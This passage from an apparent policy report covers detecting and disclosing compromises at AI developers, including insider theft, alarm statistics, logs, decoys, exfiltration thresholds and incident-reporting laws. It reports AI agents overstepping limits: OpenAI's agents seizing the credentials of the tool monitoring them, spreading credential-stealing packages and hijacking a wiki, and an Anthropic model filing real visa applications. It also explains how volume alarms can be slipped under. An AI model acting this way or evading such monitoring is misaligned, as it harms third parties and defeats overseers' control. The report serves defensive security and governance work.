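One way to reduce the bias is to search for unreported compromises. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) searched three public package registries and found 339 new malicious packages, 278 of which the registries confirmed and removed. A fifth of the malicious packages had been available for more than 400 days, with more than 1,000 downloads each. This search was possible because anyone can download and inspect a public package, whereas only an AI developer, or someone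 it gives access to, can search its training clusters.

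## Why compromises are missed and what reveals them

Statistics leave out undiscovered compromises, but public cases show how intruders and leaks went unnoticed for weeks or years. The table sorts these cases by what delayed discovery, though most of the delays had more than one cause.

| Cause of delay | Cases that support it | Cases that don't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had a full record of the access | Microsoft's download link | Google, the Ray cluster and OpenAI, which had records |
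| The account or program had permission | Ding at Google, Microsoft's test application, OpenAI's agents | PyTorch's fake package, which came from a stranger |
| Copying left nothing missing | Ding, Microsoft's email, Mercor | The Ray clusters, where miners used up computing power |
| Damage looked like a failed experiment | Possibly ByteDance | Every proven case |
| Research traffic had no stable pattern | OpenAI | Microsoft's test account, which probably had little traffic |
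| Someone saw an alert and judged it harmless | OpenAI's network scan, Microsoft's download link | Google, which had no known alert about Ding's uploads until December 2023 |
| Responsibility fell between teams or companies | OpenAI, Ray | Google, whose investigators had both the suspect and the logs |

In all four cases, evidence of the problem existed well before anyone acted on it. Google had logs of Ding's uploads, the Ray cluster kept a history of the intruders' jobs, Microsoft's own scanner had found the download link, and OpenAI had alerts. Having somebody look at this evidence would probably have helped more than collecting more data.

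Of the reasons compromises are missed, valid permission has the widest support. Ding's job gave him access to the documents, and Microsoft's test application could open corporate systems because nobody had removed its access. OpenAI reports that its agents built their first message board with the credential OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. A system that checks only whether an account has permission will approve all of these actions.

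The evidence is weakest for damage that looks like a failed experiment. ByteDance's accusation against an intern is unproven, and the company dismissed the intern within about three months. But sabotage that succeeded in this way would not become public, so the lack of examples is not very reassuring.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" the signs. Missing a sign calls for better detection, but if staff saw it and set it aside, someone needs to be responsible for deciding how to respond to such signs.

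SolarWinds fits none of these causes well, because the altered program carried a valid signature.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a research network produces a million events a day, such as logins, file openings and connections, and an intruder causes one of them. A detector catches 99 percent of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It raises an average of 0.99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day.

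If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the team needs 83 hours a day to check them all, which is the work of about ten people. Dismissing an alarm is almost always correct, which makes it easier to understand how Microsoft mislabeled the finding about its link. This is less of an excuse for OpenAI's decision in June, because the responders already knew that agents were misusing the package service.

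Combining signals changes the odds. If the team investigates only events that trip k independent detectors, each as good as the first, then

false alarms per true alarm = N × (f ÷ d)^k

where N is the number of innocent events, f is the share of them that a detector wrongly flags, and d is the share of malicious events it catches.

| Signals required | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | False alarms for each true one |
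|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.99 | 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Two | 0.98 | 1 | About 1 |
| Three | 0.97 | 0.001 | About 0.001 |

Requiring a second signal removes almost all the false alarms and misses only one more malicious event in a hundred. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents in roughly this way.

Real signals are rarely independent. A researcher who moves a checkpoint to a new cluster makes a large transfer and contacts an unfamiliar machine. If a tenth of the innocent events that trip the first detector also trip the second, the team gets 100 false alarms a day instead of one. The team should therefore pair signals that have different innocent explanations, such as a large transfer and a login from a building the employee hasn't badged into.

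A stricter detector can also help, because intruders usually act more than once. Suppose it catches half of malicious events and wrongly flags one innocent event in 100,000. With a million innocent events a day, it raises about ten false alarms daily, and an intruder who acts five times has a 97 percent chance of setting it off at least once. The chance is lower if the five actions are alike, because a detector that misses the first will probably miss the others.

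### Logs and scheduled checks

The cases provide good evidence that logs help people reconstruct a compromise, but weaker evidence that logs help people detect one before anyone suspects it. Google could trace Ding's uploads back 587 days once it had a reason to look. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days would have found none of the uploads in his main series.

The logs also have to be stored where an intruder can't reach them. An intruder with enough access can threaten the monitoring too, as when OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the tool that was monitoring them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage in which records, once written, can only be read. They also recommend logging every filter and change applied to training data, so that a developer who later finds poisoned data can work out which step let it in.

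For files that should stay the same, a scheduled integrity check limits how long a change can go unnoticed. A developer that recalculates its datasets' hashes every Sunday will find an alteration within a week, and in three and a half days on average. Reading a petabyte at 10 gigabytes per second takes about 28 hours, so a weekly check is practical for all but the largest collections. The reference hashes must be in a separate system.

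Filters are meant to catch data that was already bad when it arrived. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing them by planting samples known to be malicious. If a filter lets these samples through, someone may have tampered with the filter.

### Decoys and volume alerts

A decoy credential is a key that looks real but has no legitimate use, so monitoring for attempts to use it produces very few false alarms. Decoys work well against thieves who collect keys in bulk, as the LiteLLM malware did. OpenAI's agents checked that the Hugging Face keys they had found worked before sharing them, so a decoy among those keys would probably have raised an alarm during the check.

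The case for decoys is inferred from how the attacks unfolded, which is much weaker evidence than a trial. OpenAI is adding decoys to its research systems but has published no results, and many of RAND's experts doubted that a fake copy of the weights would fool anyone. A decoy key would not have caught Ding, who did not need anyone else's credentials.

Alerts on the volume of outgoing data are better suited to weights. OpenAI is adding these too, even for connections it has approved. A daily threshold alone isn't enough. If the alarm goes off at 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who takes 9 a day can copy a 500-gigabyte file in 56 days. A second alarm at 50 gigabytes in any 30 days would catch the same thief on the sixth day, but it would also stop more researchers with legitimate transfers.

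### Outside testing and the authority to stop

Outsiders such as Wiz, Oligo, FireEye and FutureSearch found several of the problems that companies had missed. None of them was working as a tester for the affected company. Outsiders can see only exposed systems or distributed software, so a developer has to invite someone in to test an internal cluster.

Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming (mock attacks by skilled testers) second for cost-effectiveness. The authors have a direct conflict of interest here, since Irregular sells such tests. RAND told its independent reviewers about the conflict and asked them to look for its influence. Banerjee and Aarne want American intelligence agencies to test developers' infrastructure and private companies to try to poison the developers' models.

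Mock attacks can also give a rough estimate of how many intrusions a company is missing. Suppose testers stage 20 intrusions and the security team notices 12, or 60 percent. If the team found three real intrusions over the same period, there were probably about five in total, two of them still undiscovered. With only 20 tests, the true detection rate could be from 36 to 81 percent, so the total could easily be four or eight. The estimate also assumes that real intruders are as easy to spot as the testers.

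These measures help only if someone has the authority to act on an alarm. OpenAI's new 30-minute pause rule is a sensible response to the alert dismissed in June, but it has no public track record yet. The company is also building a system that will automatically end an evaluation if the staff it calls don't respond.

### Research speed and staff privacy

Researchers object that such measures slow them down, though how much varies a lot between measures. Logs, hashes and decoys run in the background and take almost none of a researcher's time, whereas approvals and pauses interrupt work. One 30-minute pause a day takes about 2 percent of a run's time, and more if the team struggles to restart the run. Ten such pauses a day would take 21 percent, so reducing false alarms matters as much to researchers as to the security team.

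Breaches slow research too. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, along with the models derived from it. Developers can't precisely compare the delays from breaches with the delays from security controls, because they know how much a control slows them but not how many breaches it prevents. The researchers' objection is much stronger for small experiments with nothing valuable within reach than for a cluster that holds unreleased weights.

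The objection about surveillance is harder to answer. A log detailed enough to catch Ding also records what every honest engineer reads and when. A manager could use it to judge productivity or find out who spoke to a regulator. An employee who gathers documents to report a danger looks much like a thief to detection software. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington research institute's comparison of AI rules, finds whistleblower protections in most of the frameworks it covers, but not in New York's law.

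Developers can reduce the intrusion by logging access to sensitive files without monitoring private messages. They can also record each search of an employee's history and require approval from someone outside that employee's management chain. Even with these limits, keeping logs long enough to expose an old compromise also preserves a record of years of colleagues' ordinary behaviour. Monitoring is much easier to justify when the user is an AI agent, because reading its reasoning reveals little about any employee.

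### Finding a breach and disclosing it

How quickly a company detects a compromise is separate from whether and how quickly it discloses it. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but made no announcement until rumours spread in October. Mercor confirmed its breach to the press within days, but sent the notice to affected specialists 87 days after the intruder's last access. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach one day after making the connection.

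Public dates often mix the two delays. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted it, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The State Department processed none of them. Anthropic reported this itself and disclosed it in October. Those dates alone don't show how much of the five months passed before anyone noticed.

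A reporting duty can also discourage detection, because a company doesn't have to report what it hasn't found. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a legal analysis with proposals for California, therefore recommends a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief, suggests trying safe harbours, which protect companies from penalties when they report early and candidly. Aviation has a similar arrangement. The protection would need limits, or a company could neglect its security and avoid penalties by reporting the resulting breach.

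### What the reporting laws cover

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California has since joined them, and New York will follow.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | From 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
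| Theft of weights | Covered by official guidelines, which aren't binding | Only if it causes death or injury | Same definition as California |
| Models used only internally | Uncertain | Covered if the model is large enough and the incident qualifies | Same definition of an incident as California |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European AI Office. LawAI explains that lawmakers wrote the definition of these incidents for finished AI systems. The definition covers death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Stolen data doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies its own weights to an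 outside system, and the Commission says it will enforce the law using this broader definition.

Internal models are the larger gap. The Act applies to models on the EU market, and MLex (2026) reports that it exempts research, testing and development, though not testing in real-world conditions. Nobody has settled how this applies to a model that escapes a test. OpenAI did notify the EU about the Hugging Face incident. LawAI thinks the most likely trigger for the duty to notify was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way. On this view, the unreleased model that did most of the damage could not have triggered the duty on its own.

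Incident reporting has been uneven. LawAI reports that OpenAI did not notify the AI Office of an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did file a report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, even though nobody had shown measurable harm.

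California's SB 53 covers internal use more clearly, since a developer's report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. But the law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its threshold for an incident is high. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that three of the law's four incident categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition. GovAI reports that Californian officials judged that the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold.

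Even a qualifying report may include little about detection. California asks for the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description, so a developer could comply without saying when it first noticed the problem. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, and the public gets only an annual summary.

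LawAI wants California to make any theft or alteration of unreleased weights reportable when it happens, whether or not it causes harm. LawAI and GovAI also want developers to report near misses. That would have given officials a chance to learn of OpenAI's problems before July, but it risks flooding them with false alarms, as already happens to security teams. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic, combined reports for less urgent events, which would let officials concentrate on the few events that need a quick response.

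### What governments asked for in 2026

In October, after Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. Hoefer reports that it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. The White House called disclosure a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report, mentions no penalty or way to check compliance.

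States have used other powers. Fifteen of them told OpenAI to preserve its documents about the breach, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena, according to TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. California's governor ordered officials to recommend a new definition of a reportable incident that would cover cases like this one.

A bill in Congress would require reports of AI incidents to the Department of Commerce within seven days. Reportable events include theft of weights and unauthorised access to them, according to *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, a press release reprinted by the Gladewater Mirror. Developers have also voluntarily agreed to share information about unauthorised access to their models, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found few details of how they use the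 agreement.

The American rules and the bill's published summary name weights but not training data or evaluation sets. Someone who quietly altered a dataset could therefore affect a model for months before the developer was clearly required to report anything.
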